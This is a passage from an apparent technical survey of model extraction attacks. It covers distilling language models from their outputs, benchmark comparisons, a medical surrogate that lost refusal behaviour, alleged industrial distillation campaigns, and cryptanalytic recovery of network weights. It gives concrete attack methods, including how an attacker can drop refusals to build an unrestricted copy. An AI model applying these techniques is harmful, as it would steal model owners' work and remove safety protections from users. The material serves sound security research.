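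Starting from a pretrained model carries over only partly to graphs. A backbone needs a node's neighbours to compute the node's vector, and pretraining doesn't supply edges that the attacker can't see. When Podhajski and colleagues removed all edges in a test on the Physics dataset, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 77.3%. Graphs also lack a common format. GraphCLIP addresses this by relying on text, which suits citation networks and product reviews. A public language model doesn't help with a bank's transaction graph, whose features are amounts and dates, unless someone first describes those features in words.

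## Training a copy on generated text

An attacker can take a surrogate pretrained to predict the next token of ordinary text and continue that training on the victim's answers. Each token of an answer then serves as a hard label, and the vocabulary is the set of classes. The input for each label is the prompt plus the answer's earlier tokens.

For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$, the surrogate's probability of writing the whole answer is the product of its probabilities at each step. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product, which turns it into a sum:

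$$-\log p(y\mid x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the victim answers "It is Paris" and then emits an end-of-text token, and the surrogate gives these four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. The product is 0.144 and the loss is about 1.94. Almost half of the loss comes from "Paris", so training changes the surrogate's prediction of that token most.

Each term of the sum is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier. But the labels within one answer depend on one another, which causes a problem that image classifiers don't have. During training, the surrogate always predicts the next token from the victim's earlier tokens. When it generates text, it predicts from its own earlier tokens instead, so an early error can lead to a sequence that none of the victim's answers covered.

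### The loss over whole sequences

Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush worked out this kind of training in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, a 2016 paper on making small translation models from large ones. They started from a loss that compares the two models on every possible answer. With $q$ for the victim's probabilities and $\mathcal Y$ for the set of all token sequences, it is

$$L_{\text{seq}}=-\sum_{y\in\mathcal Y}q(y\mid x)\,\log p(y\mid x).$$

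No one can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible sequences. Kim and Rush replaced $q$ with a distribution that puts all its weight on one answer $\hat y$, the most likely one that a search through the large model's outputs could find. The sum then shrinks to a single term:

$$L_{\text{seq}}\approx-\log p(\hat y\mid x).$$

The attacker trains the copy on text generated by the victim, using the token-by-token loss above. An older method trained a small model to match the large model's full probability distribution at every position, which an attacker can't do if the service returns only text.

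The approximation leaves out the victim's other possible answers. For example, if the victim answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "It is Paris" 30% and "The capital is Paris" 20%, a surrogate trained only on the likeliest answer learns to say "Paris" every time. If the victim samples its answers, an attacker who asks repeatedly gets all three in roughly those proportions, and the average loss over many samples approaches the full sum.

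Kim and Rush saw this narrowing in their English–German experiments. The most probable translation they could find accounted for 0.9% of a small model's probability after ordinary training, and 16.9% after training on the large model's translations. The narrowing helped in translation, where small models trained this way scored up to 4.2 points higher in BLEU, a standard quality score, than models trained without the large one.

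### What counts as the same answer

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many sequences of one to four words it shares with a human reference. An attacker could measure a surrogate's fidelity by using the victim's output as the reference. But "The meeting starts at noon" and "We begin at twelve" share only one word, so a surrogate that writes the second where the victim writes the first would get a low score without having made a mistake.

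Liu and colleagues use BERTScore in their benchmark. It represents each token by an embedding that depends on its context, and matches it with the most similar token in the other text. For a victim's answer with token embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_m$ and a surrogate's answer with $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the two averages are

$$R=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\,\mathrm{sim}(v_i,s_j),\qquad P=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i\,\mathrm{sim}(v_i,s_j),$$

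and the score combines them as $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$. Even unrelated sentences score high on this scale, so researchers usually subtract a baseline $b$, the typical score for unrelated pairs, and divide by $1-b$. If $b$ is 0.85, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.33. A rescaled score of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that the models agree on a third of their answers.

BERTScore gives paraphrases high scores, but it can also miss important differences, and it rates "Take 5 mg daily" and "Take 50 mg daily" as almost identical. Long answers are another problem because the surrogate may reach the victim's conclusion by a different argument, or copy the victim's layout and tone but get the conclusion wrong.

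A victim that samples its tokens also gives different answers to the same prompt. If two of those answers have a similarity of 0.6 on average, a surrogate that scores 0.55 is close to the best score it could reasonably reach. Without the victim's own figure for comparison, 0.55 is hard to interpret. Tasks with a short final answer avoid part of the problem, since an evaluator can ignore the wording and compare only the chosen option or number.

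### Copying translation services

Eric Wallace, Mitchell Stern and Dawn Song applied sequence-level training to commercial services in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020). They sent the services sentences in one language and trained surrogates on the translations that came back, so they needed no human translations. In simulated attacks on their own victim models, copying also worked when the surrogate had a different architecture or the queries came from a different kind of text.

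They then copied three production systems, and the copies scored within 0.6 BLEU of the originals. The tests included English–German, which has plenty of human translations, and Nepali–English, which has few. These BLEU scores measure similarity to human translations, so the small gap shows that the copies translated about as well as the originals, but not that they chose the same words or made the same mistakes.

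The second half of the attack gives better evidence on the mistakes. Wallace and colleagues used the surrogates' gradients to find small changes to a sentence that would spoil its translation, then sent the altered sentences to the real services. Some of the resulting translations had the wrong meaning, left out content or included vulgar words. In one example, changing 100°F to 102°F in the English input produced 22°C in the German translation. This is the reconnaissance that Jagielski and colleagues describe, applied to text. However, adversarial examples can also transfer between models that different people trained separately, so a successful transfer doesn't prove that the copy is faithful.

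Translation models are unusually well suited to extraction because the task is narrow, almost any sentence makes a usable query, and the source text limits what a good answer can contain. An attacker has none of these advantages against a general chat model.

### Style, knowledge and reasoning

In 2023 many developers fine-tuned small public models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models nearly matched ChatGPT. Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training surrogates with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

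Human raters judged about 70% of the surrogates' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmark tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well, the surrogates had closed little or none of the gap between their starting model and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters often failed to notice that the facts were wrong. Imitating ChatGPT on one particular task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from a better pretrained model than from more imitation data.

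This result is consistent with how the training loss works. Most tokens in an answer carry phrasing and structure, which recur across thousands of prompts, whereas a particular fact may appear in only one answer. A copy can learn the recurring patterns quickly from a few million tokens, but those tokens can't contain most of what a large model knows.

Later work on reasoning narrows this conclusion. In 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1 and related sources to fine-tune smaller public models. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47.0% when it was trained by trial and error, without R1's solutions. DeepSeek owned both R1 and the copies, so this was not an attack, but an attacker would use the same training method.

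Far fewer examples can be enough. For their 2025 paper *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues selected 1,000 questions and collected answers with written-out reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. After training on them, a 32-billion-parameter public model solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 8. The exact gain is uncertain with so few problems, but Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 surrogates showed no comparable gain on tasks of this difficulty.

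Each query now returned a worked solution, which showed the intermediate steps as well as the result. The starting models were also much stronger, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended, and already knew most of the mathematics. Nie and colleagues' surrogates, which recovered 96% of a victim's gain on word problems, had the same advantage. These results are consistent with the 2023 finding about facts, because a surrogate can learn when to check a step or try another approach without storing much new information.

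### Training on the surrogate's own attempts

Plain imitation never uses the surrogate's own answers, so it doesn't correct the mistakes the surrogate makes when it continues its own text. Zi Liang and colleagues tried to fix this with Locality Reinforced Distillation (LoRD) in their 2025 paper *"Yes, My LoRD."* They argue that because owners finish their language models by training them on preferences between answers, an attacker should copy them with a similar kind of training.

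LoRD asks the victim once for each prompt and samples two answers from the surrogate. It then checks which of these two the surrogate has come to favour since the previous round of training. Writing $p_t$ for the current surrogate and $p_{t-1}$ for the previous one, it computes for each answer

$$\Delta(y)=\log p_t(y\mid x)-\log p_{t-1}(y\mid x).$$

If the first answer's log-probability has risen from −12 to −9 and the second's from −10 to −9.5, the changes are 3 and 0.5. LoRD labels the first answer $y^+$ and the second $y^-$, on the assumption that training has been moving the surrogate towards the victim. If the surrogate shows no clear preference yet, the victim's answer $y_V$ takes the place of $y^+$. The loss is

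$$L=\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p(y^+\mid x)}+\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p(y_V\mid x)}\right).$$

The first part of the loss raises the favoured answer above the other. The second does the same for the victim's answer, and the clipping limits how much a single example can change the surrogate. Liang and colleagues report that LoRD needs fewer queries than plain imitation. Its weakness is the assumption about direction, because a surrogate that has drifted towards a wrong answer will keep reinforcing it unless the second part of the loss corrects it.

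SODA, a preference-based method from 2026, makes a simpler comparison. In Liu and colleagues' version, the attacker first trains a surrogate by plain imitation, samples one answer $y_S$ from it for each prompt and always prefers the victim's. The loss is that of direct preference optimization, a common way to train on preferences:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_V\mid x)}{p_0(y_V\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y_S\mid x)}{p_0(y_S\mid x)}\right]\right),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

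Here $p_0$ is the surrogate before this stage, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the log-probability of the victim's answer rises by 2 and the log-probability of the surrogate's answer falls by 3, the bracket equals 5 and the loss drops to 0.47. Training therefore lowers the probability of whatever the surrogate wrote, even if it was correct and differed from the victim's answer only in wording.

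### Six attacks on the same victim

In an October 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested these methods under the same conditions. The victim was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every surrogate started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The victim always used greedy decoding, and each attack had 1,000 queries. SeqKD is Kim and Rush's plain imitation method. GAD trains a second network to tell the victim's answers from the surrogate's, and rewards the surrogate for answers that this network classifies as the victim's. QEDKS is Li and colleagues' attack, which builds new questions from the victim's answers.

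Average accuracy covers six tasks. The table lists two of them separately: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects) and GSM8K (primary-school word problems). Similarity is the rescaled BERTScore, and repetition measures how often the surrogate's text repeats sequences of four tokens.

| Attack | MMLU, % | GSM8K, % | Average accuracy, % | Similarity to victim | Repetition |
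|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 58.6 | 84.8 | 61.10 | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 63.4 | 77.5 | 61.05 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | 46.4 | 84.5 | 57.41 | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | 58.5 | 85.1 | 61.12 | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| GAD | 35.1 | 86.1 | 55.80 | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | 58.5 | 84.1 | 59.10 | 0.349 | 0.119 |

The methods rank differently depending on the measure. GAD had the best score on GSM8K but the lowest average, and its text was by far the most repetitive. Model Leeching had nearly the highest accuracy but the lowest similarity. It keeps only the final answer from the victim's text, so its surrogate learns which answers are right but not how the victim would phrase them.

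The more elaborate methods gained little or nothing over plain imitation. SODA's lead of 0.02 points over SeqKD is negligible, and their scores were bound to be close because SODA started from the finished SeqKD surrogate. LoRD scored almost four points lower on average, which doesn't fit its developers' claims, although the test covered only one pair of models and one budget.

The results are weaker evidence of how much the surrogates learned from the victim, because the main comparison gives no scores for the surrogate model before training. Meta, which developed that model, reported that it already scored 84.5% on GSM8K, about the same as four of the six surrogates. Meta may have tested it differently, but there is no clear sign that the attacks improved arithmetic at all.

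The training settings also differed between attacks. Every attack trained its surrogate with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and adds small trainable matrices to them. With Liu and colleagues' setting, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. SeqKD went through its 1,000 answers once in batches of 32, so it adjusted these numbers at most 32 times. Model Leeching and QEDKS went through their data twice in batches of 16, so they adjusted them at most about 125 times, with a step size ten times as large as SeqKD's. Some of the differences between attacks may therefore come from how far training moved each surrogate from its starting point.

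The benchmark also switched off QEDKS's use of perplexity to choose the next question. From three seed questions, the attack produced 498 questions from templates and 499 follow-ups. Its place in the table reflects this reduced version.

Liu and colleagues repeated four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries. With more queries, SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same and SODA's rose slightly, while Model Leeching and QEDKS became less accurate. Model Leeching had the sharpest fall, between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. At 10,000 queries, the SeqKD and SODA surrogates kept their accuracy, but their answers became more repetitive and much less similar to the victim's. The QEDKS surrogate's answers did not become less similar.

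More answers usually helped against image classifiers, at least until the gains levelled off. Here the surrogate started with abilities that long training on one kind of text can overwrite. The risk was greater for Model Leeching and QEDKS because they used larger steps and a second pass through the data. Liu and colleagues instead relate the differences to how each attack gathers its questions and uses the answers. Separating the two explanations would require rerunning all four attacks with the same step size.

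### A medical copy without the safety behaviour

Owners train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but a copy may not refuse them. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical language model. They trained a LLaMA-3 8B surrogate on 25,000 of the answers, also with LoRA. The attack cost about $12 and ran on one graphics processor.

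Jahan and Sun report that the surrogate closely matched the victim on ordinary medical questions. In their tests, the surrogate gave unsafe answers to 86% of prompts that asked for harmful medical help, compared with 66% for the victim and 46% for the untrained LLaMA-3.

The training data explains part of this. The questions were harmless and the attacker kept only ordinary answers, so the surrogate was never trained to refuse and saw no examples of what the victim would refuse. Image classifiers don't refuse inputs they are able to classify, so extraction research on images offers no precedent.

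The victim, Meditron, was a poor choice for testing whether safety behaviour transfers. Jahan and Sun describe it as safety-aligned, but it failed on two thirds of the prompts, more often than LLaMA-3, the model the surrogate started from. Meditron's developers warn that they haven't adapted it to give medical advice safely. It had little safety behaviour to copy, and the clearest finding is that the surrogate lost much of LLaMA-3's. That loss may have nothing to do with extraction, since other researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even without a victim. Jahan and Sun's handwritten test set also had only 50 prompts in ten categories, so one answer changes a model's score by two percentage points.

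Gudibande and colleagues found the opposite in 2023, when their surrogates became less toxic after training on ChatGPT's answers. Real conversations with ChatGPT include refusals and cautious replies, which a surrogate can learn to imitate. Whether a surrogate keeps ChatGPT's safety behaviour probably depends on whether the attacker collects examples of it, and an attacker who wants an unrestricted model can leave them out.

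### The alleged campaigns of 2024 to 2026

AI companies now say that competitors copy their models on a scale far beyond these experiments. In February 2026, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. That month, OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese developers had moved from collecting written reasoning to longer procedures that combined synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences.

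Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were programming, the use of software tools and reasoning in multi-step tasks. Anthropic also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

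Some of the alleged queries did more than collect answers to imitate. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and becomes more likely to repeat those with high scores. When the victim grades the surrogate's answers this way, the attacker gets direct feedback that LoRD has to infer. Other alleged queries asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which would produce training data like that used for *s1*.

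Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, which it bases on network addresses, account and request data, and reports from other companies. Its post describes this evidence and gives totals, but contains no logs that an outsider could check. The totals don't show how many answers the accused companies used for training or how much their models improved. MiniMax's alleged total is more than 80 times DeepSeek's, but in Liu and colleagues' benchmark even a hundredfold increase in queries didn't reliably improve a surrogate.

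The US government took up the accusations in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its new model, Kimi K3.

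A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, answered that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who saw no evidence for the claim. The dates make it implausible that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5's answers. But they don't rule out a final stage of training on those answers, since such a stage can take days or even hours, and they don't bear on whether Moonshot used answers from earlier Claude models.

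Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of the answers he analysed, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. The finding can't show whether Moonshot collected that text from Anthropic's service, since people also publish Claude's answers on the web, or how much the text contributed to K3's abilities.

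On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI warned American developers in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic accused. The agencies say that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of 5.6 million dollars misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

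The advisory is inconsistent in places. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period. The original R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, but that doesn't reconcile the two American models with the agencies' dates. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download from OpenAI. These errors or ambiguities don't refute the main accusation, but they make the lists unreliable as a record of which models were used to train which.

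China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day as groundless and without legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and says some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry also accused Washington of using security agencies to serve private commercial interests, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its story in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek's researchers had addressed an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published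 their paper on R1. They denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained text those models had generated.

The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method. The dispute is about permission. American companies forbid this use in their terms of service, while critics point out that the same companies trained their models on other people's work without asking. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

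Chinese documents confirm that the practice is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government records for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe researchers and companies using American models to write answers and code for training smaller Chinese models, and software that automates the work. This evidence doesn't depend on the accusers' logs, but it concerns Chinese industry as a whole and doesn't show how much of the ability of R1, Kimi K3 or MiniMax's models came from American answers. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without those answers, and only the companies have the data to do it.

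## Recovering weights exactly

A surrogate trained on a victim's answers only approximates the victim, however many answers it has. A smaller branch of research instead calculates the weights directly from the answers, much as one solves a system of equations. These attacks work best on ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches between on (positive) and off (zero), the output changes at a constant rate as the input changes. When a unit switches, the rate jumps by an amount that depends on that unit's weights.

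In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Crypto 2020), Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov used this to attack networks with several hidden layers. They argue that extraction is a form of code-breaking. A block cipher scrambles a message by repeating a simple step under a secret key, and a network similarly applies successive layers with secret weights. Cryptographers spent decades making ciphers resist attackers who choose their own messages, whereas neural network designers aim for accuracy.

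### How a bend reveals the weights

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1-x_2-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+1).$$

At the input (1, 2), the first unit is at its switching point, since $3-2-1=0$. Researchers call such an input a critical point. The second unit has the value 4 there, so it stays on nearby. The output's slopes in the two input directions are (1, 1) where the first unit is off and (7, −1) where it is on. The second unit contributes equally to both, so subtracting them cancels its contribution and leaves (6, −2), which is the first unit's weights (3, −1) times its outgoing weight of 2.

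The attacker doesn't know the outgoing weight and learns only that the second incoming weight is −1/3 times the first. This is enough for an equivalent copy, because rescaling ReLU units, as described earlier, and reordering units within a layer don't change the model's answers. The unit's sum is zero at the critical point, so with weights of 1 and −1/3, the bias must be −1/3.

To find critical points, the attacker picks a random straight line through the input space and estimates the output's slope at both ends of a segment. If the slopes differ, at least one unit switches in between, and the attacker keeps halving the segment until they locate the switching point.

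The bend doesn't show which side of it the unit is active on, because a unit with weights (−3, 1) and a bias of 1 would switch in the same place. The attacker can find out by changing the first unit's sum while holding $x_1+x_2$ constant, which also keeps the second unit constant. At (1.25, 1.75) the first sum is 1 and the output rises from 4 to 6. At (0.75, 2.25) the sum is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output stays at 4. The first unit is therefore inactive in the second direction, and (3, −1) has the right sign.

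Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way. Deeper layers are harder because about half the units before them are off at any given critical point, which hides the weights attached to those units. The attack therefore combines partial results from several critical points of the same unit. An error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer can also grow to $10^{-4}$ in the second and make the third unrecoverable, so the 2020 attack refines each layer before moving on.

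The table gives some of its results. The errors are the largest that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov report for any output and any weight.

| Inputs | Units in each hidden layer | Weights | Queries | Output error | Weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 32 | 25,120 | 600,000 | $6\times10^{-9}$ | $8\times10^{-10}$ |
| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | $4\times10^{-8}$ | $1\times10^{-9}$ |
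| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 | $7\times10^{-13}$ | $1\times10^{-12}$ |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 230,000 | $9\times10^{-8}$ | $7\times10^{-9}$ |

The network with 100,480 weights classified handwritten digits, and the attack on it took less than an hour. MAZE, which trains a surrogate on synthetic images, used ten times as many queries and copied its victim models imperfectly, although those models were larger and of a different kind.

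The attack needs much better access than a typical image service provides. The attacker must know the number and width of the layers, be able to send any real numbers as input, and receive the raw output in 64-bit precision. An ordinary picture file can't hold arbitrary real numbers.

### Deeper networks

The test for signs fails if no input changes one unit's sum without affecting the others, which is common when a layer is wider than the one before it. The 2020 attack then has to try combinations of signs, and a layer of 256 units has $2^{256}$ of them. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaces this search with methods whose running time grows only as a power of the network's size. One method changes the input slightly to raise a unit's sum, then to lower it, and compares the effects on the output. The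 larger effect usually comes from the change that turns the unit on, and repeating the test at many critical points makes the result more reliable. The paper applies its methods to a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that this experiment assumed the attacker already knew each unit's weights up to sign. In practice, attacks had rarely recovered those weights beyond the third hidden layer. They found two causes. If a unit in the previous layer is off at every critical point the attacker has collected, the equations don't determine the weight attached to it, and the calculation can return a wrong value. Critical points from deeper layers can also be so consistent with one another that they seem to belong to the layer under attack.

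With fixes for both problems, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each from queries alone. The extracted networks' outputs were within 0.036% of the victims' on 73% of the input space. The victim trained on CIFAR-10 had about 25,000 weights and biases, 98% of them in the first layer, so the advance was more in network depth than in size.

Later attacks also dropped the requirement that the attacker know the architecture. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) guess a layer's width and raise the guess one unit at a time. If the layer has eight units and the guess is ten, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in two zeros. Their method also identifies the last hidden layer, so the attacker knows when to stop.

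Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. When a convolution is written as an ordinary layer, its rows are mostly zeros and repeat the same few numbers. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used these patterns to work out the size and spacing of the filters, and they report recovering the architecture of every convolutional network they tested. The exact attacks have therefore moved towards realistic image models, but ResNet-34, the victim in Knockoff Nets, has about 21 million weights, many times more than any network that these attacks have recovered from queries alone.

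### When the victim returns only a class

With hard labels, the attacker can't measure slopes, because the label stays the same until it changes to another class. The attacks instead follow the boundary between two classes. The attacker starts with two inputs that receive different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them to find a point on the boundary. The boundary is flat near that point, and small test movements reveal its tilt. The attacker then follows the boundary to a bend, where a hidden unit switches on or off. The attacker can calculate the unit's weights, up to sign, from the tilts on both sides of several such bends.

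*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack of this kind that aims for a functionally equivalent copy. The researchers tested networks with up to 100,000 parameters and reported running times of several hours on a single processor core, but the work of finding the signs grew exponentially. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues proposed a polynomial-time attack at the Eurocrypt 2025 conference.

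*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Akira Ito, Takayuki Miura and Yosuke Todo, 2025) disputes the claim that hard-label extraction is polynomial. Some units in deep layers are on for all or nearly all inputs, so their critical points don't exist or are extremely rare. The paper proposes recovering such a unit's weights from the bends that units in the next layer cause.

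*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes another weakness. In the Eurocrypt experiments on trained networks, the program that found the signs had access to the victim model's internals. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues later demonstrated a complete attack from labels alone, but on an untrained network with three hidden layers. Its weights were specially constructed in a way that makes the signs easier to find.

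Ito and colleagues found a way to determine signs without further queries. A unit's weights affect the tilt of the class boundary only when the unit is on. The attack compares the unit's weight vector with the tilts on both sides of each bend and finds the side where the match varies more. In a test where both methods started from error-free weight vectors, on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units, the attack gave the right sign for 506 of 510 units, compared with 337 for the earlier method on the same data.

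They then ran the whole attack on trained classifiers of digits and clothing, with 16 units in each hidden layer. It needed about 5.3 billion queries for four hidden layers and 106 billion for six. At Google's minimum price in 2016, attacking the four-layer network, which has roughly 13,500 parameters, would have cost about $2.7 million. Almost all the queries went into finding bends.

The copies gave the same class as their victims on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. The attack did not recover units that switch on for at most 1% of such inputs. These units could still matter for real digits, so the agreement rate on digits may differ.

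| Attack | Answer from the victim | Hidden layers | Units in each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | Raw output | 1 | 128 | All outputs within $4\times10^{-8}$ |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Raw output | 8 | 256 | Signs, with the rest assumed known |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | Raw output | 8 | 8 | Within 0.036% on 73% of the input space |
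| Ito and colleagues | Class only | 4 or 6 | 16 | Same class on at least 98.4% of random inputs |

Two other papers address parts of the hard-label attack. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also uses the tilt of the class boundary and claims to recover all signs exactly in polynomial time. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the step that works out which bends belong to the same unit. It reports speedups of several orders of magnitude on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Faster calculation makes these attacks easier to run, but the attacker still has to make the queries that find the bends.

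### Why language models resist

These attacks move an input in tiny steps, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. It also rounds its calculations, often to 16 or 8 bits, which hides the small differences an attacker needs to estimate slopes. Carlini and colleagues (2024) add that production language models are far larger than any network extracted this way and contain components, such as attention, that the attacks can't handle.

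Their units usually aren't ReLUs either. Many language models use GELU or SiLU, which resemble a ReLU but curve smoothly where a ReLU bends. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov called piecewise linearity the only assumption fundamental to their attack. Their attack still depends on it, but later researchers have found that the curvature of smooth units can also reveal weights.

For a single smooth unit with weight vector $w$, the second derivatives of the output form a multiple of the matrix $ww^\top$. With weights of 3 and −1, this matrix has the rows (9, −3) and (−3, 1), so the ratio of the weights is again −1/3. The weights −3 and 1 give the same matrix, so the overall sign of $w$ remains unknown. A real layer adds up the matrices of many units, and the attacker has to separate them by comparing several outputs.

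In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) tested this on image classifiers built from transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They attacked the feed-forward block, a small network inside each transformer layer. With 8,193 queries, they recovered weight directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU. These correspond to angles of about 23 and 20 degrees, so the recovery was only approximate. After they fitted the block's other weights and put the substitute block into the original classifier, the classifier gave the same class as before on more than 92% of images.

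Many recent language models use a gated block, which multiplies the outputs of two sets of units. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, attacked blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Their attack queries the block with each input and its negative. Half the difference between the block's outputs for the two inputs doesn't depend on the signs of the gate's weights, so the attack can use it to find the weights' sizes first. It can then find the signs from half the sum, which does depend on them.

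With high-precision calculations, the recovered blocks had a median error below 1% in every case and below 0.001% for six Qwen layers. In four lower-precision tests, the median error ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and no copy reproduced every stored weight.

Both attacks assume that the attacker can send numbers directly into a block and read its output. An API customer sends a prompt and receives tokens, with dozens of layers in between. Shi and Fu say that deriving the block's responses from the model's final output is unsolved.

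### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues avoided most of these obstacles by starting from the last layer. The last step before the probabilities is always a matrix $W$ times the hidden state $g(p)$, so the attack doesn't depend on how the earlier layers produce the hidden state, and the attacker doesn't need to vary the prompt continuously.

Suppose a model has four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. Three prompts give the logit vectors (1, 2, 3, 0), (3, 1, 4, 5) and (0, 1, 1, −1). In each, the third logit is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. The third vector is also 0.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. However many prompts the attacker sends, they will never find more than two independent vectors. Stacked together, the vectors form a matrix of rank two, which is the hidden size. One matrix that fits is

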